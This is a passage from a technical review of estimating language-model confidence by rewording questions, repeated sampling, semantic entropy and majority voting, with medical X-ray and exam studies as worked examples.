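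Variance can be split in the same way. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) represent each answer as a point in a space where answers that agree lie close together. The total variance of the points is the average variance within a wording plus the variance between the wordings' averages. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the answers about the first X-ray have a total variance of 0.24, of which 0.08 is within wordings and 0.16 is between them. This method can treat answers as partly similar, without having to put them in the same group or in different ones.

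Cox and colleagues call uncertainty between wordings "epistemic" and uncertainty within a wording "aleatoric". These labels could mislead a reader, because in statistics "epistemic" usually refers to ignorance and "aleatoric" to unavoidable chance. If a model answers yes 60% of the time to every wording, its uncertainty would be labelled aleatoric, even though the model may just be unable to detect whether there is an effusion.

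Both splits overstate the effect of wording when there are few answers per wording. With only one answer each, the calculation can't detect variation within a wording, so it attributes all the spread to differences between wordings. The next table shows the size of this error for a model that answers yes with probability 0.6 to each of four wordings. The true value of B is zero, but chance differences between the samples raise the measured value.

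| Answers per wording | Average measured value of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 bits |
| 2 | 0.39 bits |
| 5 | 0.13 bits |
| 10 | 0.06 bits |

With one answer per wording, a model that ignores the wording scores higher on average than the first X-ray's true value of 0.610 bits. Five answers per wording are usually enough to tell the two X-rays apart, since the first would average 0.68 bits and the second 0.13, but they are too few to detect a slight effect of wording. A system can allow for sampling error by shuffling the 20 answers among the wordings many times and recomputing B after each shuffle. If the original value is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, chance could explain it.

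Shyr and colleagues reduced the effect of random variation between replies by averaging the meaning of 100 replies to each of five prompts before comparing the averages. This is practical for evaluating a model before a hospital buys it, but 500 calls per case is far too many for a live conversation.

### Why rewording might reveal the model's confidence

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, gave an early explanation of what agreement across rewordings measures. They tested three small open models, now long outdated, on multiple-choice science questions. A model reworded each question by replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, rebuilding the question more freely, or adding detail. For each question, they drew ten rewordings, took the tested model's most likely answer to each, and used the share of rewordings that produced the most common answer as the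 model's confidence.

Their argument is easiest to follow with two possible answers, A and B. Let m be the gap between the model's scores for A and B, averaged over wordings, and suppose that a particular rewording shifts this gap by ε. At temperature 0, the model answers A whenever m + ε is above zero. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with centre 0 and scale 1, then

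$$P(m + \varepsilon > 0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The right-hand side is also the probability the model would give A at temperature 1 if the score gap were m. So if the average gap is 1.0, about 73% of rewordings lead to A, and the model's probability of A at that gap is also about 73%. Someone with no access to the model's scores could recover that probability by rewording the question and counting how often the model answers A.

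The result depends on the rewordings shifting the scores by the right amount. The share of A rises to 88% if the scale is 0.5 instead of 1 because the rewordings are too mild, and falls to 62% if the scale is 2 because they are too drastic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is generally unknown. They chose how much to vary the wording by balancing accuracy against calibration, which requires questions with known answers.

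The shifts must also centre on zero. A rewriting model that always writes formally would push a model like MedGemma-4B towards "no" every time, and the count would then estimate MedGemma's confidence when asked formally. A single bell curve also won't fit if the wordings fall into two clumps, as they do for the first X-ray. Yang and colleagues plotted 100 shifts per question and found roughly a bell curve, which is encouraging, but the plots cover only one model and one set of questions.

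Some of Yang and colleagues' rewordings also changed the question. One original asks which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the options include saliva in the mouth and enzymes in the stomach. The expanded version adds that the change happens "through enzyme secretion", which hints at the wrong option. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the harder science questions fell from 74% to 60% when the questions were expanded. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings may have destroyed the meaning completely, and their method had no step for discarding them.

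Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, offer a different argument, which doesn't need the logistic curve. Think of the right answer as the height of the ground. Rewordings move along a contour line, where the height stays the same. If the model's own map rises or falls along that line, the map must be wrong somewhere nearby. Song and colleagues prove that, for small changes to the input,

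$$\frac{\text{variance of the model's output}}{\sigma^2} \approx \lVert\nabla \hat f\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

where σ is the typical size of the changes, ∇f̂ is the slope of the model's map, and θ is the angle between the directions in which the model's map and the true one climb fastest. More variation means a steeper map, a larger angle, or both.

Variation in a model's answers across true rewordings reveals an error, but a model can also give the same wrong answer to every rewording. For example, a map that is 100 metres too high everywhere has the right slopes, so θ is zero and the model's output never varies along a contour line, yet every height on it is wrong. The proof also treats the answer as a single smoothly changing number, which Song and colleagues call too simple to describe language models realistically.

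### More wordings or more repeats

A system limited to 12 answers per question could generate all 12 from one wording, or two from each of six wordings. Cox and colleagues tested such choices on GPT-3.5 with 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They scored each question by the variance of its answers, and the table gives the AUROC of that score for telling wrong answers from right ones.

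| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

A new wording was more informative than another answer to the same wording. Six wordings answered once each did at least as well as one wording answered 12 times, with half as many answers. The results varied by about a point between runs, so the difference between four wordings answered three times each and six answered twice each means little. Rewording also improved the scores without lowering accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved them but lowered accuracy.

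The benefit of using several wordings depended on the model. Cox and colleagues compared Llama 2 before and after chatbot training. With 12 answers per TriviaQA question, using six wordings instead of one raised the chatbot's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the raw model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. Differences between wordings also accounted for a larger share of the chatbot's variance. This suggests that chatbot training can make a model more sensitive to wording, though the comparison covers only one pair of old models.

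Song and colleagues used nine rewordings per question and collected repeated answers to each one. Leaving out the repeats lowered the AUROC from 0.788 to 0.743 on TriviaQA and from 0.780 to 0.604 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. This is compatible with the findings of Cox and colleagues, who kept the total number of answers fixed, because leaving out the repeats also reduced that total. Repeats help when added to the rewordings, but not when they replace rewordings to keep the total the same.

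The advantage of rewording looks smaller in a study of newer models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models on three sets of general questions, with five answers per question. A method that used the original question and four rewordings averaged an AUROC of 0.776. Among methods that repeated one wording, semantic entropy averaged 0.761 and the best method averaged 0.783. The methods also score disagreement differently, so this comparison isolates the effect of rewording less well than the table above.

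All these figures are for predicting errors, and six wordings answered once each may be the best use of six calls for that purpose. To also determine whether the wording is responsible for differences between the answers, a system has to repeat at least some of the wordings. Four wordings answered three times each, the best split of 12 calls for TriviaQA, works reasonably well for both purposes.

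### Rewordings that remove an ambiguity

If a question has two possible meanings, a model that rewords it may keep only one of them without flagging the ambiguity. For example, "collapsed lung" can mean a pneumothorax or atelectasis, but the model might produce only questions about pneumothorax, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", "Does the X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and "Is there air in the pleural space?" The answers to all three could agree, and the system would report a stable answer even though the user may have been asking about atelectasis.

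Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, tested whether variation in a small vision model's answers could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. The questions were about ordinary photographs, and the ambiguous ones could refer to more than one thing in the picture. When a program replaced the words that most affected the model's output with dictionary synonyms, the AUROC for this distinction was 0.708. When a language model reworded the questions freely, the AUROC fell to 0.637, and the answers to ambiguous questions varied less than when the researchers repeated the original wording.

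This AUROC doesn't measure how well rewording separates right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't contradict Cox and colleagues' finding that rewording helps to predict errors. The comparison covers only one model and one set of questions, but the effect also appeared with a second version of the method, which changes the wording by fixed rules and needs no access to the model's internal signals. In four tests on text and images, Chen and colleagues had a language model apply these rules, and it did worse each time than a simple program applying them.

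Those rules swap single words for dictionary synonyms, expand "who's" to "who is", replace "who" with "which person", or add a phrase such as "Hey so" to the start. A program can apply them without understanding the question, so they can't determine what it means. A medical system couldn't adopt them unchanged, because the synonym rule uses the most common sense of each word, which may be wrong for words like "discharge" that have a special meaning in medicine.

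The equivalence test in step two should catch some of these cases. For example, a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung in one sense of the term, but the reverse need not be true. However, the model that checks equivalence may make the same assumption as the model that rewrote the question, so it is safer to check the original question for ambiguity first and to keep its wording in the set. Chen and colleagues drew five answers to the original question and one to each altered version.

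Even then, a model may interpret an ambiguous question the same way every time. Chen and colleagues' method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions with the largest model they tested. For many of the missed questions, the model gave at most two different answers across all the wordings.

### Cost, delay and the number of wordings

In the X-ray example, the system makes one call to write the rewordings, five to check them and 20 to answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot makes one call. Grouping free-text answers takes dozens more comparisons, though a much smaller model can do them. The delay grows less than the number of calls because the calls within each step can run at the same time, so the user waits for four successive steps instead of one. For questions that recur, such as whether an X-ray shows an effusion, a developer can write and check the rewordings in advance, which removes two of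 the steps.

The studies used five to 12 answers per question, except those that repeated each of many rewordings. Yang and colleagues found that the AUROC kept improving with more rewordings, while accuracy gradually fell. Their Brier score, which penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, was best at about five rewordings.

These numbers suit a general estimate of confidence. They are less reassuring if the aim is to find an occasional wording that flips the answer. If one wording in ten does so, the chance that all of k rewordings miss it is

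$$(1-0.1)^k$$

which is 59% for five rewordings and 35% for ten. It takes 22 to bring it below 10%. The formula assumes that the rewordings vary as much as the ways in which real people ask. A language model's rewordings probably resemble each other more than that, so the true chance of missing the flip would be higher.

A system can save money by working in stages. It might answer the original question and three rewordings once each, and stop if all four answers agree and a mistake would do little harm. If the answers disagree, or if the question concerns something serious, such as a possible brain haemorrhage, it would try more rewordings and answer each version more than once. Song and colleagues name cost as a limit of their method, and suggest that a system should decide as it goes when to stop rewording.

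### Cheaper signals

A model's internal probabilities can replace the repeats. If the answer is a single word, the probability the model gives to "yes" is the share of yes answers that endless repetition would produce. Four wordings then need four answers instead of 20, and small samples no longer distort B. But the developer needs access to those probabilities, and the model has to answer immediately. If it reasons in writing first, it may already have settled on yes before the final word, and that word's probability then reflects only that one line of reasoning.

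Other methods reduce computation further by using a single wording. Yang and colleagues compared their rewording method with the probability the model gave its answer when asked once. Rewording better separated right answers from wrong ones in all nine combinations of model and question set. But the single probability had a better Brier score in seven of the nine, largely because rewording had made the models less accurate.

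Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer was right. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.687, against 0.790 for semantic entropy. It did worse on kinds of question missing from its training, which is a serious weakness for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

Shyr and colleagues measure internal stability by the average entropy of the next token, which also takes little compute. This entropy can be high merely because the same diagnosis can be phrased in many ways. Comparing it across wordings can also miss a flip in the answer. For example, a model that says yes 20% of the time to one wording and 80% to another has the same entropy, 0.722 bits, for both.

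The method that gives good results with the least compute needs no access to the model's internals. The model lists several possible answers in one reply and gives each a probability, with an option for "none of the above". In Wang and Zhang's comparison, this method had an average AUROC of 0.771, almost the same as the method that uses four rewordings. For GPT-5-mini, it did better than the rewording method on all three sets of questions.

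Running the full check only when the probabilities in such a list look doubtful can miss answers that depend on wording, because the list comes from a single wording. In the first X-ray example, the model answers yes every time it is asked "Can you see fluid around the lung?", and it might well assign yes a probability of 95%. The full check would then be skipped, even though the answer changes when someone asks about a pleural effusion.

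## What agreement across wordings says about correctness

When a model answers yes to one wording of a question and no to another, exactly one of the answers is right, but the flip doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues found that rewording questions about tumour slides changed many answers without changing accuracy, so the rewordings must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. If two wordings of a set of yes-or-no questions are also equally accurate, each is right on about half of the questions where the model flips, however accurate the model is overall. On multiple-choice questions, both answers can be wrong, so each wording is right on at most about half of the flipped questions.

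The absence of a flip is weaker evidence. Suppose a model gets a share a of yes-or-no questions right with either wording and flips on a share f. Where its two answers agree, its accuracy is

$$\frac{a - f/2}{1-f}$$

The next table applies this to three models that each flip on 10 of 100 questions.

| Right on all questions | Right where it flips | Right where it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 94% |
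| 75% | 50% | 78% |
| 60% | 50% | 61% |

Flips account for five of the first model's ten errors but only five of the third model's 40. The third model repeats its other 35 errors when the questions are reworded. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's main results, MedGemma-27B was right on 76.7% of questions about the US X-rays and flipped on 10.6% of pairs. If rewording left its accuracy unchanged, about 80% of the answers that agreed would be right.

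Asking a question in several wordings helps show whether an answer is correct only if the model's wrong answers vary with the wording. If two doctors are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, they will be right 84% of the time when they agree. Asking one doctor twice and hearing the same answer may add nothing. A model's answers to different wordings come from the same training and share its gaps, so their agreement is more like one doctor repeating an answer than two doctors agreeing.

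### Radiology questions asked 15 times

Most medical research on agreement and correctness repeats a single wording of each question. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer questions about 706 medical images, repeating each question 15 times at a temperature of 1. They measured semantic entropy, or how much the answers varied in meaning, and discarded the questions where it was high. They judged whether the model was right from a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1.

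GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. For GPT-4.1, 499 questions remained, and the reported accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8%. The 63.8% is probably a misprint for 68.3%, which matches the reported 13.5-point gain and the results for the two sets of images that make up the total.

About 79 of the 334 GPT-4o answers that passed the filter were still wrong, as were about 158 of the 499 from GPT-4.1. These were 23% of GPT-4o's wrong answers but half of GPT-4.1's, so the filter was less useful for the newer model, whose errors varied less. In one case, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" all 15 times.

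The limit was also looser than it may seem. Wienholt and colleagues use logarithms to base 10, so their stricter limit of 0.3 is about one bit. A question passes even if nine of its 15 answers have one meaning and six have another. On a yes-or-no question, the limit would reject only the most even split, eight against seven.

The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the mix of questions. The larger image set had 125 questions of each of four types: how the image was made, which plane it shows, which organ it shows, and what is abnormal. The table gives accuracy before and after filtering and, in brackets, the number of questions kept.

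| Question type | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, kept | GPT-4.1, all | GPT-4.1, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 81.6% | 84.2% (114) | 83.2% | 85.2% (115) |
| Plane | 71.2% | 79.0% (105) | 76.0% | 77.8% (117) |
| Organ | 69.6% | 77.3% (75) | 80.8% | 83.6% (110) |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 36.4% (11) | 12.8% | 9.7% (31) |

The filter removed most of the abnormality questions, which the models usually got wrong. If it had removed the same number of questions of each type at random, GPT-4o's accuracy on this set would still have risen from 59.0% to 72.6%. It actually rose to 79.0%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from answering fewer abnormality questions. For GPT-4.1, the share was nearly nine-tenths.

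This is still useful if a system receives all four types of question. But a radiologist already knows which organ an image shows and wants to know what is wrong with it. GPT-4.1 was right on only three of the 31 abnormality questions it answered most consistently, slightly lower than its rate on all 125. Results were more encouraging on the second set, 206 images for which the models had to give a diagnosis. The filter kept 126 of these images and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34.5% to 45.2%, though more than half of the answers it kept were still wrong.

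### Exam questions in women's health

Agreement was a better sign of correctness on text questions in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025). Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues turned more than 1,600 questions from the UK's specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology into short-answer questions. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have memorised them. The model was asked each question ten times in the same wording and was right about half the time.

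Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 0.62. Semantic entropy worked about equally well on questions that required clinical reasoning (0.77) and on factual ones (0.74), although GPT-4o got only 39% of the reasoning questions right and 56% of the factual ones.

Three specialists then checked a random sample of 105 questions. When all ten answers fell into one group, the specialists judged that group's answer right 90.5% of the time. When the answers fell into two groups, they judged the larger group's answer right only 10.5% of the time. The AUROC rose to 0.97 when calculated using the specialists' marking.

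That figure is probably too optimistic. Judging by the percentages, only about 21 questions had a single group. For those questions, the specialists marked just 57% of GPT-4o's most probable answers as right, though an answer should be as correct as the group it belongs to. Either the grouping or the marking must have been inconsistent. The specialists found the grouping fully successful for only 30% of questions, because it sometimes put different meanings in one group or split one meaning between groups.

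The main analysis has another bias. Penny-Dimri and colleagues counted an answer as wrong whenever two groups of answers tied for largest, which happens most often when they are scattered. This rule creates part of the link between disagreement and error, although a real system would also have trouble choosing between tied answers.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Google's Flan-PaLM answered US medical exam questions 41 times each, again in one wording. When it withheld the answers with the least agreement, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose, reaching 82.5% when it withheld answers to 45% of the questions.

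### Errors that repeat

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between agreement and correctness. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B specialist-level medical questions with ten options and drew five answers to each, without rewording the question. On 200 questions, agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the model repeating the same wrong answer.

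Only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, so chance could move this AUROC by about 0.1 in either direction. Another score, the gap between the model's probabilities for its top two options, had an AUROC of 0.391 on these 200 questions and 0.506 on the full 500. Agreement might therefore weakly predict correctness here, but it is unlikely to do so as well as in women's health, where its AUROC was 0.76.

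Repeated errors may not fully explain the finding, either. Qwen got 14.8% of the 500 questions right, and random guessing would get 10%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew only about 5% and guessed right on another 9 or 10%. Most of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, which no measure of confidence can identify in advance. The finding is a good reason to distrust agreement when a model scores close to chance, but it is weaker evidence about a model that gets half the questions right.

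Unlike agreement across wordings, looking up evidence helped. When She et al. gave Qwen the five most relevant documents from a library of 10,000, its accuracy rose from 14.8% to 26.0%, which still left nearly three-quarters of its answers wrong. The library came from training material for an easier exam, so a better-matched one might have helped more.

Many systems save time by searching only when the model's answer seems uncertain. On the 200-question sample, using agreement to decide when to search gave 17.5% accuracy, compared with 19.4% for deciding at random and 27.0% for always searching. If a model gives the same wrong answer across wordings, that answer will seem certain, and the system will skip the search that might have corrected it.

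Newer models did much better on these questions. Five of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, got between 30.5% and 57.5% right without looking anything up. For these models, She and colleagues tested only how well stated confidence predicted correctness, and found AUROCs from 0.408 to 0.614. We don't know how well agreement would have predicted it.

Models often repeat errors on questions about images too. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers to each question from each of eight models, without rewording the question, and used the agreement among a model's answers as its confidence. All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. The table shows one family of models in three sizes.

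| Model | Average agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 86.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.4% | 65.1% |

The larger models were more accurate, but their answers also agreed more across wordings, so the gap between agreement and accuracy remained. When nearly every question gets 95% agreement or more, agreement varies too little to help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.530 to 0.606 for three mid-sized models on questions with fixed options, such as yes or no. It did better on open-ended questions, at 0.666 to 0.751.

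A developer can correct the overconfidence with a set of questions whose answers are known. If answers with 95% agreement are right 65% of the time, the system can treat 95% agreement as 65% confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, a simple correction of this kind cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 40 points to about 10. It left the AUROC unchanged at 0.643, because a repeated error still ranks above a right answer with less agreement. The correction also depends on the mix of questions, so one fitted to all of Wienholt and colleagues' questions would set confidence far too high for those about abnormalities.

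To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues also sampled answers using a slightly altered copy of each image, with its medical content intact, and measured how the answers shifted. Combining this measure with agreement raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC on open-ended questions from 0.643 to 0.750, but the gains on questions with fixed options were inconsistent.

### A misleading but familiar pattern

A model can repeat an error because the question resembles a common one with a different answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions to exploit this for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In one question, a patient is taking blood thinners, which often precedes a brain bleed in exam questions. But this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still answered that there might be one.

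Each model answered every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by up to ten days between runs. No clinician would change their answer over such a small age difference, so the experiment resembles rewording more than simple repetition does, though it tests only one trivial kind of change. Kim and colleagues chose agreement as their measure because earlier medical research had found it more reliable than token probabilities or a model's stated confidence.

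The four best models got 48 to 52% right, against an average of 66% for five physicians, and the models' agreement made them look more reliable than they were. Of 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of the 15 runs on nine and wrong in at least 11 on another eight. So on the 17 questions where it was fairly consistent, it was wrong almost as often as it was right.

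A patient whose illness looks like a more common one presents much the same problem as a trick question, though trick questions don't represent typical patients. A doctor may well want a second opinion on such a patient, but rewording the question would leave the misleading pattern in place.

### Answers to real rewordings

Studies that repeat one wording can't show how well agreement across rewordings predicts correctness. In the earlier example of a possible pleural effusion, a filter like Wienholt and colleagues' would have kept the answer to "Can you see fluid around the lung?" because that answer never varied when the question was repeated, and the conflict appeared only when the question was reworded. Rewording improved error detection on general-knowledge questions, so it may do so in medicine too.

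Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, used rewordings to decide when a model should answer, although their questions were about everyday photographs and their models are now old. The model first answered the original question. A second, smaller model took the picture and that answer and generated up to five new questions that the answer would fit. The first model answered these too, and Khan and Fu measured reliability by the number of matching answers.

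More matches generally meant fewer errors. On questions that needed outside knowledge, a model called BLIP could answer the 25% of questions it was most confident about while keeping its error rate to 20%. Among the questions where all five new answers matched, it could answer 44% at the same error rate. But only about 40% of the questions were in that group, so the 44% is roughly 18% of the whole set. Requiring five matches identified a more reliable group, but it would have let BLIP answer fewer questions in total than relying on its confidence alone.

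If BLIP had answered every question in that group, between 40% and 45% of its answers would still have been wrong. On questions that people had written to fool such models, full agreement helped little or not at all. With the error rate limited to 30%, BLIP could answer 9% of all these questions but only 4% of those with five matches.

Many of the new questions were not strictly rewordings. For a picture of surfers and the answer "1", they included both "how many people are in the water?" and "what is white on the ground?" A model can give different answers to those two without being inconsistent. Khan and Fu still found the method useful, perhaps because a model that interprets a picture well can answer various questions about it.

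Writing questions to fit an answer would be risky in medicine. If a model's answer wrongly includes a pneumothorax, the second model might generate the question "Which lung has collapsed?", which assumes that one has. The reply would then support the original error. It is safer to write the rewordings from the user's question alone, before the model has answered.

### Consistent answers without the image

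A model that reads medical images can also be consistent because it relies on the question and makes little use of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this on 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present on a US chest X-ray. They counted how often the answer stayed the same when they replaced the X-ray with a blank image, and how often it changed when they swapped in another patient's X-ray.

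| Model | Flip rate with the real X-ray | Same answer with a blank image | Changed answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B changed its answer least often of the three models when questions were reworded, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 85% of the time. (The paper's main results rank the two MedGemma models in the opposite order.) A hospital that chose a model by its flip rate alone might pick the one that depends least on the image.

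These percentages don't prove that MedGemma-27B ignores X-rays, because even a perfect reader would often give the same answer without one. If a finding is present on 20 of 100 X-rays and the reader says no when shown a blank image, its answer would be the same with and without the X-ray 80% of the time. Swapping in a random patient's X-ray would change its answer only 32% of the time, because usually both patients would lack the finding.

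When questions about whether a finding was present were reworded, MedGemma-27B's flip rate on blank images was only 15.2%, so most of its answers were consistent across wordings without any evidence behind them. Its flip rate was lower with real X-rays. The X-rays made a much bigger difference to MedGemma-4B, whose flip rate on blank images was 44.3%.

MedGemma-27B was also the most accurate of the three, with 74.8% right on the 1,842 questions that had verified answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it has learned roughly how common each finding is. A model that relies on those frequencies can score well if most X-rays in the test lack the finding. But it will tend to miss the finding in patients who have it, and rewording the question will not reveal the error.

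The same problem appears in models that read tumour slides. Zhang and colleagues tested four models with reworded questions, and SlideChat was the most consistent. But it lost no accuracy when they removed the slide or replaced it with a different one, so its consistency doesn't show that it had examined the patient's tissue.

Developers can make the swap test more informative by choosing pairs of patients with different right answers, such as one with a pleural effusion and one without. A model that reads the images correctly should then change its answer whenever developers swap the images and keep it whenever they reword the question. A model that always answers no would pass the rewording test but fail every swap.

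## Settling a disputed answer by voting, looking up evidence or asking

When a model's answers disagree, the system can try to reach a firm answer before it hedges or withholds one. It can take a majority vote if the answers vary at random, look up evidence if the model lacks medical knowledge, or ask the user if the question is ambiguous or leaves out a fact. The system has to identify the cause first, because the wrong remedy can make an unresolved answer look settled.

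### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting as a way to improve answers to reasoning problems. The model works through the same problem many times with some randomness, writing out its reasoning before each answer, and the system picks the most common answer. Wang and colleagues expected right answers to agree more often than wrong ones, because mistakes in reasoning can lead to many different answers. With 40 attempts at each problem, Google's PaLM model solved 74.4% of a set of school maths problems, up from 56.5% with a single attempt. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its own text didn't help. The model solved 74.1% when the researchers adjusted that probability for the length of the text, and 59.9% when they didn't.

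For a yes-or-no question, suppose the system collects five independent answers, each with probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

Voting makes a model more accurate if it is usually right, but less accurate if it is usually wrong. If each of five answers is right 70% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If each answer is right only 40% of the time, the probabilities are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right 32% of the time. With 11 answers, the majority is right 92% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second.

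With more than two options, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose each answer is right 40% of the time and the errors are split evenly among three wrong options. The right option then wins a vote of five 51% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. But if all the errors fall on one tempting wrong option, the right one wins 32% of the time.

Answers from one model share the same gaps, so they lack the independence this arithmetic requires. A model that is right 70% of the time on average may have a 70% chance on every question, in which case five votes raise its accuracy to 84%. Or it may always get the same 70 of 100 questions right and the other 30 wrong, in which case voting changes nothing. A more realistic model might always get 50 right and 20 wrong, and have a two-in-three chance on each of the other 30. Five votes would raise its accuracy from 70% to about 74%.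 Voting can't correct the repeated errors that She and colleagues found on specialist questions.

Voting gave mixed results in an early test on medical questions. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a vote over 11 answers raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy on US medical exam questions by more than 7% but lowered it on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. The voted answers used step-by-step reasoning and the single answers they were compared with did not, so the reasoning, rather than the vote, may have caused the drop.

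If the dispute comes from the wording, a vote over repeats of one wording only reproduces that wording's usual answer. The vote has to include several wordings, and its result then depends on which ones the system writes. In the earlier pleural effusion example, the model mostly answered "no" to formal wordings, and "yes" would win by 12 votes to 8. If the system had written two additional formal wordings and the model had answered them like the other formal ones, "no" would have won by 16 to 14.

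Voting also gives the user the same answer whether the count was 12 to 8 or 20 to 0, so the system should keep the count and tell the user when it was close. Hiding a close vote is most dangerous when one possible error is much worse than the other. For example, if six of ten answers tell a patient with a headache to rest and four say to go to hospital, a patient who is given only the majority answer could die.

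A system can also show the answers to the model instead of counting them. Chen and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, up to three altered versions of a question, along with its usual answer to each. They told it to weigh these against an accompanying text and settle on one answer. Accuracy on general questions rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, but the model was still wrong about two-thirds of the time or more. Some of the questions were also ambiguous, and a firm answer to those only means that the model has chosen an interpretation for the user.

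### Looking up evidence

A search brings in information from outside the model, which a vote can't do. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, built a medical model, Med-Gemini, that searched the web when its own answers disagreed:

1. The model answers the question several times, writing out its reasoning.
2. The system computes the entropy of the answers. If it is low, the system returns the majority answer.
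3. If it is high, the model reads its conflicting answers and writes three search queries that might resolve the conflict.
4. The system adds the search results to the prompt and returns to the first step.

Med-Gemini's accuracy on US medical exam questions rose with each round of search, from 87.2% to 91.1%. For difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model listed ten possible diagnoses, and one round of search increased the share of lists that included the right one by 4 percentage points. Newer models have scored higher on the exam questions without searching. In She and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96% of 200 such exam questions correctly.

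The third step is still a good idea because it focuses the search on the disagreement. A query copied from "Is this drug dangerous?" may find mostly reports of harm, while one based on two conflicting answers is more likely to find evidence on both sides.

The second step is less reliable. She and colleagues found that disagreement barely predicted errors on the hardest questions, where searching helped most. On two easier sets of questions, the model's probabilities predicted its errors well, but searching every time raised accuracy by only 2.4 points on one set and lowered it by 1.4 on the other. They recommend searching by default wherever nobody has tested the trigger for searching.

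Evidence doesn't settle a dispute if the model reads it differently each time. Yun and colleagues' models reached different conclusions from the same trial abstracts when the question was worded to favour the opposite answer. One of Med-Gemini's training examples includes a search result that can be read in two ways. A woman has heavy periods, bruises easily and has a clotting time, labelled PTT, of 43 seconds. The search result gives a normal range of 60–70 seconds for the PTT and 30–40 seconds for a variant of the test, the aPTT. A model that took the labels literally would conclude that her clotting time wasn't prolonged. Med-Gemini describes it as prolonged, which fits only the aPTT range, and correctly chooses von Willebrand disease, an inherited bleeding disorder.

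A system could reduce this risk by using the evidence to answer one neutral question, such as "What do the trials show about the safety of X?", and basing its reply to every wording on that answer. The answer could still be wrong, but it would no longer depend on whether the user sounded hopeful or worried.

Searching also can't supply facts about the patient. Saab and colleagues had at least three US physicians check each exam question, and the physicians agreed that 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure or a lab result. Med-Gemini's answers tended to disagree more on flawed questions, which included both these and questions whose official answer was wrong or debatable. A system that searched whenever its answers disagreed would therefore sometimes search on questions that no website could settle. Searching wouldn't settle the disputed X-ray either, because a guideline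 can describe what an effusion looks like but can't show whether this patient has one.

### Finding the missing fact

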